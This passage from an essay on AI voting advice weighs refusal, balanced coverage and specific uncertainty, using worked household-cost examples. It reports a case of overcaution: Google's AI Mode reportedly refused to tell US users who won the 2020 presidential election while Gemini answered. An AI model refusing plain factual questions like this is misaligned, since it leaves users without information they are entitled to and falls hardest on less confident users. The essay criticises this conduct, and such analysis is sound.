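Refusing to give voting advice is the simplest way to prevent an AI adviser from giving slanted advice, and it suits companies that want to avoid controversy. But it can also block plain facts. In late October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, would not tell American users who won the 2020 presidential election. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden when tested. *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports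 that AI Mode answered correctly in several other countries. Google blamed a technical gap, but nobody outside the company could check that explanation.

Refusal also protects people unequally. After a refusal, the Los Angeles voter rephrased the question and got her recommendation, but a less confident user might not have tried again.

Presenting both sides avoids some of these problems, but Hall's objection to unchecked campaign claims still applies, and giving each side equal space can mislead when the effects are unequal. If one plan would cost a household 900 a year and the other nothing, two balanced paragraphs would hide the difference.

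Stating uncertainty helps only if it is specific. A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the voter judge this one. It would be more useful to tell the couple that A's published plan would leave them 600 worse off over four years and 1,800 better off over eight, that A might not pass it, and that nobody can say what either party would do to their pay. An adviser would have much less room to slant the answer if the measures, dates and households were the same for every party and were chosen before anyone saw the results. The Dutch planning bureau already works roughly this way.

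A chatbot that declined to answer would leave the couple with the campaigns' claims, which are just as selective and no easier to check. A's leaflet would mention the tax cut, B's leaflet would mention the childcare subsidy, and the couple would have to add up the figures themselves.
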